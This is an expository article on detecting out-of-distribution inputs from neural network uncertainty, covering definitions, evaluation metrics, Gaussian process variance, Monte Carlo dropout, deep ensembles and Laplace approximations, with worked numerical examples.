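# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with neural network uncertainty

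## What it means for a network to recognise an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model is unlike the model's training data. It is needed because a neural network has no built-in way to reject an input. A classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs will compute a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog" from any image of the right size, whatever the image shows. In 2015 Yarin Gal, then a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, illustrated the problem with an ostrich. A person who has seen some cats and dogs should label a new cat photo with fairly high confidence, but should have very low confidence if forced to label an ostrich as a cat or a dog. Gal wanted neural networks to behave the same way. He proposed running one network repeatedly on the same input, with random parts of it switched off each time, and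 using the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty.

The practical reason to detect unfamiliar inputs is safety. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should raise an alert and hand control to the driver when it meets an object unlike anything in its training data. Whether the spread of several predictions can trigger that alert depends partly on what "unfamiliar" means, which is harder to define than it seems from the ostrich example.

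### New classes and changed conditions

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is improbable under the distribution that produced the training data, or that lies outside its support, the set of inputs that distribution can produce. All other inputs are in-distribution. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) use this definition in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, though they are careful not to present it as definitive.

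The ostrich belongs to a class that was absent from training, so the classifier has no correct answer to give. Researchers call this semantic shift. A cat photographed at night or drawn as a cartoon looks unlike the training photos, but "cat" is still the right answer. The usual name for this is covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation of labels to inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same.

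Nobody wants a confident label for the ostrich, but most users would like the night-time cat labelled correctly, without an alarm. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that engineers design networks to ignore such changes of appearance, so using the same network's uncertainty to detect them works against the design. Detectors do confuse changes of appearance with new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested leading methods on familiar classes under changed conditions and found a significant drop in performance, apparently because the methods had been responding mostly to appearance. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification as one exception to the preference for generalising, because a cautious operator may want the model to reject anything that deviates from the training conditions,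 even if a correct label exists.

### Why no single definition is agreed

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "deviate markedly from other members of the sample", and notes that "markedly" is not quantified. Applying the definition therefore requires choosing a distance measure and a cutoff. The choice of distance matters because two images can be close pixel by pixel but far apart in the features that a trained network computes from them.

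The obvious criteria from probability theory for calling an input OOD work poorly. One is that the input lies outside the support of the data distribution. Natural photographs plausibly occupy a thin region of the space of all pixel arrays, and D'Angelo and Henning note that minor noise is likely to push a photograph out of it. Applied strictly, this criterion would then classify slightly noisy photographs of cats as OOD.

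A cutoff on probability density has a different problem, because in high dimensions the densest point can lie where samples almost never fall. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the density peaks at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about 32 from it. A density cutoff would accept the origin as the most familiar input. An alternative is to use the typical set, roughly the region where samples do fall, but D'Angelo and Henning object that this concept applies to sets of inputs and can't be used to judge a single one.

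Li and colleagues add that being improbable and coming from another distribution are separate properties. Whether x came from another distribution depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), and nobody can compute the numerator without specifying the alternatives. In their toy case, the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and the OOD data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1, so the ratio is exp(2x − 2). An input at x = −3 is very improbable under the training distribution, but it is about 3,000 times more probable under that distribution than under the alternative, so flagging it would be a mistake in this case.

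In practice, what counts as OOD depends on the application. Yang and colleagues treat new classes as the default target but allow for tasks in which any change of input counts. Engineers who certify autonomous systems use the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system's safety claims hold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) measures inputs against this domain. An ostrich is OOD for a cat-and-dog classifier under any sensible definition, but the lack of a single definition becomes a problem when someone wants a guarantee, because a proof that a method detects OOD inputs has to start by defining them.

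### Confidence and the two kinds of uncertainty

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax confidence is the largest of the class probabilities. With logits of 4.6 for cat and 0 for dog, the confidence is 0.99. Logits of −20 and −24.6 also give 0.99, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If an image of an ostrich lowers both logits by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so they don't show that the image fits both classes poorly.

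Softmax confidence reflects how strongly a network favours one known label over the others, but Li and colleagues argue that people routinely mistake it for a judgement about where the input came from. A cat-and-dog classifier may be confident about an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs. Even if a network is calibrated on familiar inputs, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies, ordinary training does not control its probabilities on unfamiliar ones.

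Low confidence is hard to interpret because it can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as with a photo so blurred that it could show either of two animals, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. A photo of an ostrich may be perfectly sharp, but a network trained without ostriches has no examples that determine how it should respond to them. Proponents of uncertainty-based detection therefore concentrate on epistemic uncertainty.

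Calling models' disagreement about OOD inputs "epistemic", meaning reducible, is questionable. D'Angelo and Henning note that true label probabilities exist only where the data-generating process does. For models trained to tell cats from dogs, there is no true probability that an ostrich is a dog, and unlimited data on cats and dogs might not reduce their disagreement about ostriches. D'Angelo and Henning keep the word for lack of a better one.

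### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector usually applies a scoring function S to each input x and flags x as OOD when S(x) exceeds a threshold τ; otherwise it accepts x. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) states this rule in its general form. The simplest such score is one minus the softmax confidence. Li and colleagues report that, despite its conceptual faults, this score remains highly competitive with more elaborate ones.

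A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an in-distribution input, or miss an OOD input by accepting it. Lowering the threshold τ reduces misses but increases false alarms. An engineer setting τ usually has plenty of familiar data but no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, so a natural choice is the value that accepts 95% of held-out familiar inputs. This sets the false alarm rate at 5%, but the miss rate depends on which OOD inputs the network encounters.

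Benchmarks often report FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, but its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. If in-distribution inputs are positive, as in Li and colleagues' usage, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. If OOD inputs are positive, it is the share of in-distribution inputs the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that the two conventions gave markedly different numbers.

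The most common summary is AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as τ varies, and it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more uncertain than a random in-distribution input. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance performance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

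A detector can have a good AUROC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs with a 5% false alarm rate. For every 1,000 inputs, it raises about 50 false alarms and about one correct alarm, so only about 2% of its flags are correct. AUROC doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are. It also depends on which OOD inputs the tester picked, and Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, warn that it therefore reflects both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift being tested.

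### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

A single network's softmax output can express aleatoric uncertainty, but it doesn't show how much another equally plausible network's predictions would differ. Sampled uncertainty measures this difference as the spread of predictions across several random draws of the weights or several separately trained networks.

The standard way to measure the spread in classification uses entropy. The entropy of a prediction p is H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, in bits. For two classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when the prediction is even. Averaging the sampled predictions and taking the entropy of the average gives the total uncertainty, which splits exactly in two:

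entropy of the mean prediction = average entropy of the sampled predictions + mutual information

The average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information is the remainder, and it measures disagreement between the sampled models, meaning how much one would learn about the predicted label by finding out which model produced it. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits Houlsby and colleagues with introducing this use of mutual information.

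Two sampled networks that each give a probability of "cat" are enough to see how the split works.

| Probabilities of "cat" | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the top row, both networks split their probability between classes, which is appropriate because the animal is too blurred to identify. In the middle row, each network assigns nearly all its probability to one class, but the two networks favour different classes. The averaged prediction is identical in both rows, so a detector that used only its entropy could not distinguish them.

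Ambiguous inputs are often confused with unfamiliar ones in real data. Li and colleagues studied images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to which human annotators had assigned more than one valid label. Networks trained on ImageNet were significantly more uncertain about these images than about other in-distribution images. Using the uncertainty of a single network's prediction to distinguish them from images of new classes gave an AUROC of only around 0.6. Mutual information is meant to help separate the two, because it is zero for an ambiguous image when all the sampled networks predict the same even split between labels.

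Disagreement between networks cannot reveal an unfamiliar input when they all make the same confident mistake. Suppose the image is an ostrich and two networks both give "cat" 0.99. A real cat that both classify correctly at 0.99 produces the same numbers, so no score computed from these predictions can separate the two images. More generally, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) notes that mutual information, which measures disagreement, can never exceed the entropy of the mean prediction, so it must be low when the mean prediction is confident. If the sampled networks are all confident in the same mistake, sampling more networks of the same sort will not expose it.

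The method therefore assumes, as D'Angelo and Henning state, that the models that remain plausible after training agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. Training gives some support to the first half of this assumption, because every sampled model has to fit the same data, which pulls their predictions together where the data are dense and the labels clear. But the ordinary training objective does not push the predictions apart elsewhere. Two networks that both learned to tell cats from dogs by the shape of the ears may well treat an ostrich's head in the same way.

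How the models behave away from the data then depends on how they behaved before training. D'Angelo and Henning point to a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel as one model whose behaviour before training suits out-of-distribution detection, at least in low-dimensional regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and this kernel makes a function's values at two inputs less correlated the further apart the inputs are.

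## Why a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel grows uncertain away from its data

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, so each of its predictions comes with a variance. In the *Regression* chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) define the process as a set of random variables, any finite subset of which is jointly Gaussian. The random variables here are the values f(x) of an unknown function at different inputs x.

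A mean function and a covariance function specify the whole process. Users normally set the mean to zero. The covariance function, or kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′), and through it the user says which inputs should have similar outputs. The formula for the squared exponential kernel is:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′|² / 2l²)

Here s² is the prior variance and l is the length scale, roughly how far the input must move before the function's value changes much. The correlation between two function values is 0.61 at a distance of one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. *Gaussian Processes for Regression* (Broderick, 2026) lists this kernel as a very common choice. Gal (2015) gave it as his example of a kernel for which model uncertainty increases far from the data.

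### From prior to posterior

Under the prior, the distribution before any data arrive, f(x) has mean 0 and variance s² at every input. Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing the effect of the data as drawing many functions from the prior and discarding those that disagree with the training points. The remaining functions all pass through or near the training data, so they agree there. Several length scales away, the data barely constrain them, and they spread out about as widely as they did under the prior. Neural network methods that estimate uncertainty from samples rely on the same pattern of agreement near the data and disagreement far from it.

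A Gaussian process doesn't need the sampling, because the distribution of the remaining functions, the posterior, has an exact formula. Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, x_n with labels y₁, …, y_n, and each label equals the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². At a new input x, the posterior mean and variance of f(x) are:

mean = k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

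The vector k_x lists the covariances between the new input and each training input. The matrix K holds the covariances between the training inputs, and σ²I adds the noise variance along its diagonal. Inverting K + σ²I reduces the weight given to noisy labels and to training inputs that are very close together, because nearby inputs provide nearly the same information about the function and would otherwise be counted twice.

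The mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. The first term of the variance is the prior variance, and the second, which is never negative, is how much the data reduce it. Predicting a noisy label instead of f(x) adds the same σ² to the variance at every input, so it doesn't change which inputs score as most uncertain.

### One training point

The formulas are easiest to follow with a single training point at x = 0, a length scale of 1, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. K is then just the number 1, K + σ²I is 1.01, and k_x is exp(−x²/2), so

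variance = 1 − exp(−x²) / 1.01

The table gives this variance at several distances, along with the values for a shorter and a longer length scale.

| Distance from the training point | l = 0.3 | l = 1 | l = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With a length scale of 1, the variance is close to the noise level at the training point and, two units away, almost back to the prior variance of 1. Uncertainty grows away from the data only until it reaches this ceiling, so inputs at x = 5 and x = 5,000 both get a variance of 1. A detector built on this variance can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but it can't rank the very unfamiliar ones.

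Unbounded uncertainty isn't necessarily better. In Bayesian linear regression with f(x) = wx and a Gaussian prior on w, the variance of f(x) grows in proportion to x² without bound, but it depends on distance from the origin rather than from the data. If all the training inputs were near x = 100, the variance would still be lowest at x = 0, where there is no training data.

Raising the length scale l to 3 stretches the curve by a factor of three. With the same data, the variance at an input two units away falls from 0.98 to 0.37. The user's choice of l therefore determines whether that input counts as unfamiliar.

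The variance formula doesn't contain the training point's label. If the label were 2, the posterior mean would be 1.98 at the training point, 1.20 one unit away and 0.02 three units away, back near the prior mean of zero. A label of 200 would multiply these means by 100 and leave every variance unchanged. With the kernel and noise level fixed, one could therefore compute all the variances before collecting any labels. This is convenient for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which depends on where the inputs lie. It also means a label that is very unlikely under the model does not make the model any less certain nearby.

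### The link to density estimation

The squared exponential kernel gives every input the same prior variance. Adding a training point never raises the posterior variance at any input, a result Rasmussen and Williams leave as an exercise to prove. They warn that this holds for Gaussian process priors with Gaussian noise, not for models in general. Distant training points have almost no covariance with a new input, so they barely reduce its variance. A low variance is therefore good evidence of training data nearby.

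D'Angelo and Henning make the connection to the input distribution explicit. They rewrite the variance as

variance = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ(x) are the entries of (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate a probability density by placing a small bump on each data point and adding up the bumps. Loosely, then, the variance behaves like a constant minus p(x), the density of the training inputs. This is the property an OOD detector needs if "out-of-distribution" means improbable under p(x).

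The resemblance is closest when the training points lie several length scales apart. K is then nearly the identity matrix (with s² = 1), and the variance is approximately

1 − Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / l²) / (1 + σ²)

which is a constant minus a sum of Gaussian bumps. When training points crowd together, the analogy gets looser. Suppose 100 training points sit at x = 0 and one sits at x = 10, with the other settings as before. A density estimate is 100 times higher at 0 than at 10. The posterior variance is about 0.0001 at 0 and 0.01 at 10, and next to a ceiling of 1 both are tiny. So one stray image in the training set, perhaps there by mistake, makes its surroundings look almost as familiar as the middle of the data. The variance is a better guide to whether any training data lie nearby than to how much.

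D'Angelo and Henning's argument also contains a small error. They state that the weights βᵢ are never negative, which would make the sum a collection of positive bumps, but Rasmussen and Williams plot the same weights and some are negative. For example, with training points at 0 and 1 and a new input at −1, the weights are about 0.81 and −0.35. Adding the point at 1 still lowers the variance at −1, from 0.64 to 0.55, so the error affects the interpretation of the sum as a density more than the practical conclusion.

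That conclusion holds up well in low dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning drew 50 training points from two concentric rings, leaving an empty disc in the centre and an empty band between the rings. Both regions are OOD even though training data surround them, so a detector that learned only the outer edge of the data would miss them. The Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel was uncertain in both. Kernels derived from common network architectures did not produce this result, which weakens the analogy with neural networks.

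The analysis above applies to regression. A classifier's labels don't have Gaussian noise, so the posterior has no exact formula and the density argument doesn't carry over directly. D'Angelo and Henning saw similar behaviour in two-dimensional classification with networks designed to imitate this kernel, but they present it as an observation that still needs a theoretical explanation.

### Choosing the distance and the length scale

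Users usually choose the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the observed labels after averaging over all functions in the prior. The labels therefore influence the variance indirectly, through the length scale.

Rasmussen and Williams show the effect of a poorly chosen length scale. They generated data from a process with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fitted the data with length scales of 0.3 and 3, choosing the remaining parameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. At 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005, because a function that varies so quickly can pass through almost every point, and the error bars widened rapidly between points. At 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, and the fit was a slowly varying function with a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher at the true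 length scale of 1.

A length scale that fits the labels well may still be wrong for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Rasmussen and Williams also fitted a Gaussian process to a robot arm, predicting the torque at one joint from the positions, velocities and accelerations of all seven joints. Each of these 21 inputs had its own length scale. If some joint's velocity hardly affects the torque, tuning on the labels will tend to give that velocity a very long length scale, and then even a velocity far outside the training range will barely raise the variance. This is sensible for predicting torque, but it means an engineer couldn't rely on the variance to detect whenever the arm did something new.

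### Why pixel distance fails

Choosing a distance is much harder for images. D'Angelo and Henning tested the squared exponential kernel on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They trained each Gaussian process to distinguish two digits, such as 0 and 1, using 1,000 images and the labels −1 and 1, so that the exact regression formulas applied. The unfamiliar inputs were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. The results below are averages over five pairs of digits.

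| Length scale | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |

These are respectable scores, but the theory gave the kernel no visible advantage. The density argument doesn't apply to a kernel derived from a ReLU network with one hidden layer, yet that kernel reached 0.884 on the other digits and 0.995 on clothing. Test accuracy was nearly the same at all three length scales, so it would not have helped in choosing one. The best length scale for detecting digits differed from the best for clothing, although on the digits the gap in scores between length scales 5 and 10 was much smaller than the variation from one pair to another.

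Pixel distance can be larger for a harmless change to an image than for one that changes which digit it shows. Suppose pixels range from 0 for black to 1 for white. A slight loss of contrast that changes each of a training image's 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a squared distance of 784 × 0.01 = 7.84. Turning five black pixels white, which might close a gap in a stroke and change how the digit reads, gives a squared distance of only 5. With one training image, a length scale of 5 and the earlier noise level, the variance is 0.28 for the faded copy and 0.19 for the altered digit. Shortening the length scale to 1 raises both variances above 0.99, so the model treats even the faded copy as unfamiliar.

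D'Angelo and Henning found this trade-off in the MNIST data. Test digits fell outside the low-variance region when the length scale was too short, and OOD images fell inside it when the length scale was too long. The first error occurred because 1,000 training images are too few to cover a space of 784 dimensions. No value in between avoided both errors, since some OOD images were closer to the training set, pixel by pixel, than some test digits. D'Angelo and Henning also proposed a stricter check, in which inputs are drawn from the low-variance regions to see whether they look like the training data. They concluded that the variance on these images was not suitable for generating digits.

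One remedy is to keep the kernel but replace pixel distance with a measure that reflects what the images show. *GP-Adapter* (2026) does this with features computed by CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and text in a common form. It fits separate Gaussian processes for each class to a handful of examples, and their predictive variance can be used to detect OOD inputs. Using so few examples also avoids the other practical obstacle, matrix inversion, whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of training points. For the robot arm, Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training cases and resorted to an approximation built on 4,096 of them.

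When a Gaussian process uses learned features, its variance can only reflect differences between inputs that the features preserve. If the feature extractor maps an ostrich to the same point as a cat in the training data, the distance between them is zero and the variance for the ostrich is low, even with a squared exponential kernel. Networks with a Gaussian process as their output layer have the same problem.

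## How uncertainty is sampled from a neural network

In regression, a Gaussian process has an exact formula for its variance, but a neural network doesn't. Putting a prior distribution over the weights makes it a Bayesian neural network, but nobody can write down the resulting posterior for a network of useful size. Researchers instead collect a limited number of networks that all fit the training data reasonably well, and use the spread of their predictions as a substitute for the posterior variance. The methods differ mainly in where these networks come from, which determines how much computation they need and on which inputs they disagree.

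### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. On every training pass it sets randomly chosen units to zero, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Users normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*.

To make a prediction for an input x, the user runs x through the trained network T times, with a fresh random set of units switched off each time, and collects the outputs ŷ₁, …, ŷ_T. In regression, the prediction and its variance are:

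mean = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t

variance = (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − mean² + 1/τ

Apart from 1/τ, the second line is simply the sample variance of the T outputs. The term 1/τ stands for noise in the labels, like σ² in a Gaussian process, and τ comes from the formula

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

Here N is the number of training examples and p is the probability that a unit stays on (most software takes the probability of dropping it instead). The weight decay λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights during training. The prior length scale l expresses how quickly the user expects the function to vary. The user sets p, λ and l.

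With 200 examples, p = 0.9, λ = 0.0001 and l = 1, τ is 22.5 and 1/τ is about 0.044. Suppose five passes on a familiar input give 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, while five on an unfamiliar input give −2, −1, 2, 5 and 6. Both means are 2, but the predictive variances, which include the 1/τ term, are 0.064 and 10.044.

This l matters much less than the length scale of the squared exponential kernel. Once the network is trained, changing l only changes 1/τ, which is the same for every input. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani fixed l at 0.01 for most datasets, searched for the τ that gave the best predictions on validation data, and used the formula to calculate λ from τ.

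In classification, the user averages the softmax probabilities over the passes and can then compute the entropy or the mutual information score. The method's main advantage is that it works on any network already trained with dropout. The only extra computation is the T passes, which can run in parallel, and Gal and Ghahramani found that ten were enough for a reasonable estimate.

### Why dropout might approximate a Gaussian process

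Switching units off at random doesn't look much like Bayesian inference. The argument that it is a form of it appears in the appendix that Gal and Ghahramani (2015) wrote to the dropout paper. For a network with one hidden layer, it starts from a Gaussian process with the kernel

k(x, x′) = ∫ p(w) p(b) h(wᵀx + b) h(wᵀx′ + b) dw db

where h is the non-linearity, the function that each hidden unit applies to its weighted input, such as ReLU or tanh. The integral is an average over infinitely many random hidden units. Replacing it with an average over K random units turns the Gaussian process into a network with K hidden units and random weights.

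The posterior over those weights is still intractable, so Gal and Ghahramani approximate it with a simpler distribution, in which the weights leaving each unit take learned values with probability p and are zero otherwise. Training chooses the learned values to make this distribution as close as possible to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The general technique is called variational inference.

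The quantity to minimise has two parts. The first is the error on the training data, averaged over the random zeros. Dropout training estimates this average by drawing new zeros on every pass. The second part keeps the approximation close to the prior and reduces to weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore already carries out the approximation. With more layers, the same argument leads to a deep Gaussian process, in which the output of one Gaussian process is the input of the next.

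The derivation has a weak step. It starts with narrow Gaussians around zero and around the learned value, then shrinks their width to zero, which makes the divergence from the prior infinite in the limit. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by stopping at the smallest width a computer can represent, so the divergence contains a large constant that doesn't affect training. Even if one accepts this step, the derivation shows only that the training objective favors the distribution closest to the posterior within a very restricted family, and that distribution may still be a poor approximation.

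A more important limit for detecting unfamiliar inputs is that the squared exponential kernel's link to density estimation doesn't carry over to networks with ReLU or tanh units. The non-linearity determines the kernel, as Gal emphasised, and these units give different kernels. Gal and Ghahramani suggest that cosine units might suit a user who expects a smooth function and wants uncertainty to increase far from the data.

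### The early demonstrations

Gal and Ghahramani first tested the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which follow a regular yearly cycle. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the series and had them extrapolate. None of the networks continued the cycle, and neither did a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. With dropout off at test time, the five-layer ReLU network predicted 0 far from the data, with no indication of uncertainty. They also ran the same network 1,000 times with dropout on, using that many passes to get a smooth plot. The spread of its predictions grew with distance from the data, as did the Gaussian process's uncertainty.

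A tanh network's spread stayed bounded. To make it visible, Gal and Ghahramani plotted it at eight standard deviations instead of the two they had used for the other models. Training with a dropout probability of 0.1 or 0.2 made almost no difference to the spread once the networks had converged.

The reason for the difference is easiest to see with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units. If unit i receives the weighted input aᵢ(x) and its learned output weight is mᵢ, the variance across passes is

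Σᵢ p(1 − p) mᵢ² h(aᵢ(x))²

A ReLU unit that is active far from the data has an output that grows in proportion to distance, so the variance eventually grows with the square of the distance. A tanh unit's output stays between -1 and 1, so the variance has an upper limit. The squared exponential kernel also has one, so the limit is not a defect in itself, but with tanh units the variance may already be near its limit at the training data. The growth with ReLU units is also weaker evidence than it seems that the variance reflects distance from the data, because, as in Bayesian linear regression, the growth need not depend on where the data are.

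Results were less favourable inside the range of the data. On a second series, reconstructed solar irradiance with some sections removed, the dropout network fitted well but gave lower uncertainty than the Gaussian process across the missing sections. Gal called this a well-known limitation of variational approximations, which tend to underestimate variance.

For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits, with a dropout probability of 0.5 before the last layer. They then ran 100 passes on each of 12 images of a 1, rotated by successive angles. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the middle images, the logits of different classes overlapped from pass to pass, and the softmax output for the predicted class ranged over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is the behaviour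 a detector needs. On the most rotated images, however, Gal noted that the uncertainty about class 7 was low. These were still images of a 1, so the passes had agreed on a wrong answer.

Gal and Ghahramani sketched an idealised two-class classifier to show why the order of averaging and applying the softmax matters. At a point far from the data, applying the softmax to the average function value gives a confidence of 1, while applying it to each possible value and then averaging gives 0.5. Suppose the first logit exceeds the second by 50 in half the samples and falls short of it by 30 in the other half. The average difference is 10, which the softmax turns into a confidence of 0.99995. In each individual sample, the probability of the first class is practically 1 or practically 0, so the average probability is 0.5. The benefit of averaging after the softmax depends on the spread being large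 compared with the mean. Gal and Ghahramani assume this in their sketch, but real networks may not satisfy it far from their data.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same architecture and training data, each trained with a different random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Ten networks need ten times as much computation to train and run as one, and ten times as much storage. But each member is a complete, fully trained network, whereas each pass of Monte Carlo dropout uses the same network with some of its units randomly switched off.

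It isn't obvious that changing the seed should measure anything about the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) takes a frequentist view, treating uncertainty as how much the predictions would change if someone collected the training data again. The bootstrap imitates collecting new data by giving the existing examples random weights and retraining. Jain and Bates proved that, under fairly strict assumptions, the mutual information between bootstrapped models converges to the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows.

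They then divided the bootstrap estimate into a part due to resampling the data and a part due to the seed. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, measuring both parts meant training 110 networks, ten on the full data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions. The other datasets were ImageNet, 900 images of skin lesions (ISIC) and 120,000 news articles (AG News). The first two numeric columns of the table are slopes of fitted lines, so they give average relative sizes.

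| Dataset | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

An ordinary ensemble's disagreement therefore mostly estimates how much the outcome of training depends on chance. It misses the effect of drawing a different dataset. That effect was between a fifth and a little over half as large. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles succeed because they capture the larger effect.

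This finding is in some tension with the theorem behind it. The theorem assumes that training finds the single best set of weights for each dataset, in which case the seed would make no difference. But the seed accounts for most of the disagreement, which suggests that these networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Jain and Bates acknowledge that two of their assumptions, correct specification and identifiable parameters, look doubtful for deep networks. Their measurements also concern test points from the same datasets, so they don't establish how the two components behave on unfamiliar inputs.

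Using different seeds or resampled data doesn't guarantee that ensemble members will disagree where there are no data. If every training label is 0, for example, all members might learn to output roughly 0 everywhere, and resampling wouldn't help because every resampled label would also be 0. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that bootstrap sampling has no mechanism for uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data. They propose giving each member a second network with fixed random weights and adding its output to that of the trainable network. Near the data, training makes the trainable network cancel the fixed network's output. Elsewhere nothing forces this cancellation, so differences between the fixed networks can remain in the members' outputs. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on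 the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) distinguishes this source of diversity from random initialisation and resampled data, and proposes a prior over the data distribution as another.

### Laplace approximations and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It places a Gaussian around the trained weights, with a covariance that reflects how far the weights could move before the fit became much worse. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate this covariance as

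C = ( (1/σ²) Σₙ g(xₙ) g(xₙ)ᵀ + D )⁻¹

where g(xₙ) is the gradient of the network's output at training input xₙ with respect to the weights, σ² is the noise variance, and the diagonal matrix D contains the inverse prior variance of each weight. If changing the weights in some direction would alter the predictions on the training data, the variance in that direction is small. If it would barely affect them, the variance stays close to that of the prior.

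Drawing weights from this Gaussian and running the resulting networks gives poor predictions, because many of the draws no longer fit the training data. In a one-dimensional test by Foong and colleagues, the error bars from this method would have filled the whole plot. The alternative is to treat the output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. The variance at a new input x is then g(x)ᵀ C g(x) plus the noise variance, which can be computed without sampling. This variance is high if the output at x depends on combinations of weights that the training data did not determine.

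Computing the curvature takes one backward pass for each training example. The slowest step is inverting a matrix with a row for every weight, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. For a network with ten million weights, the matrix would have 100 trillion entries, so large networks need an approximation that takes less time and memory. The sampled networks are also all close to a single solution, whereas an ensemble can include solutions that are far apart.

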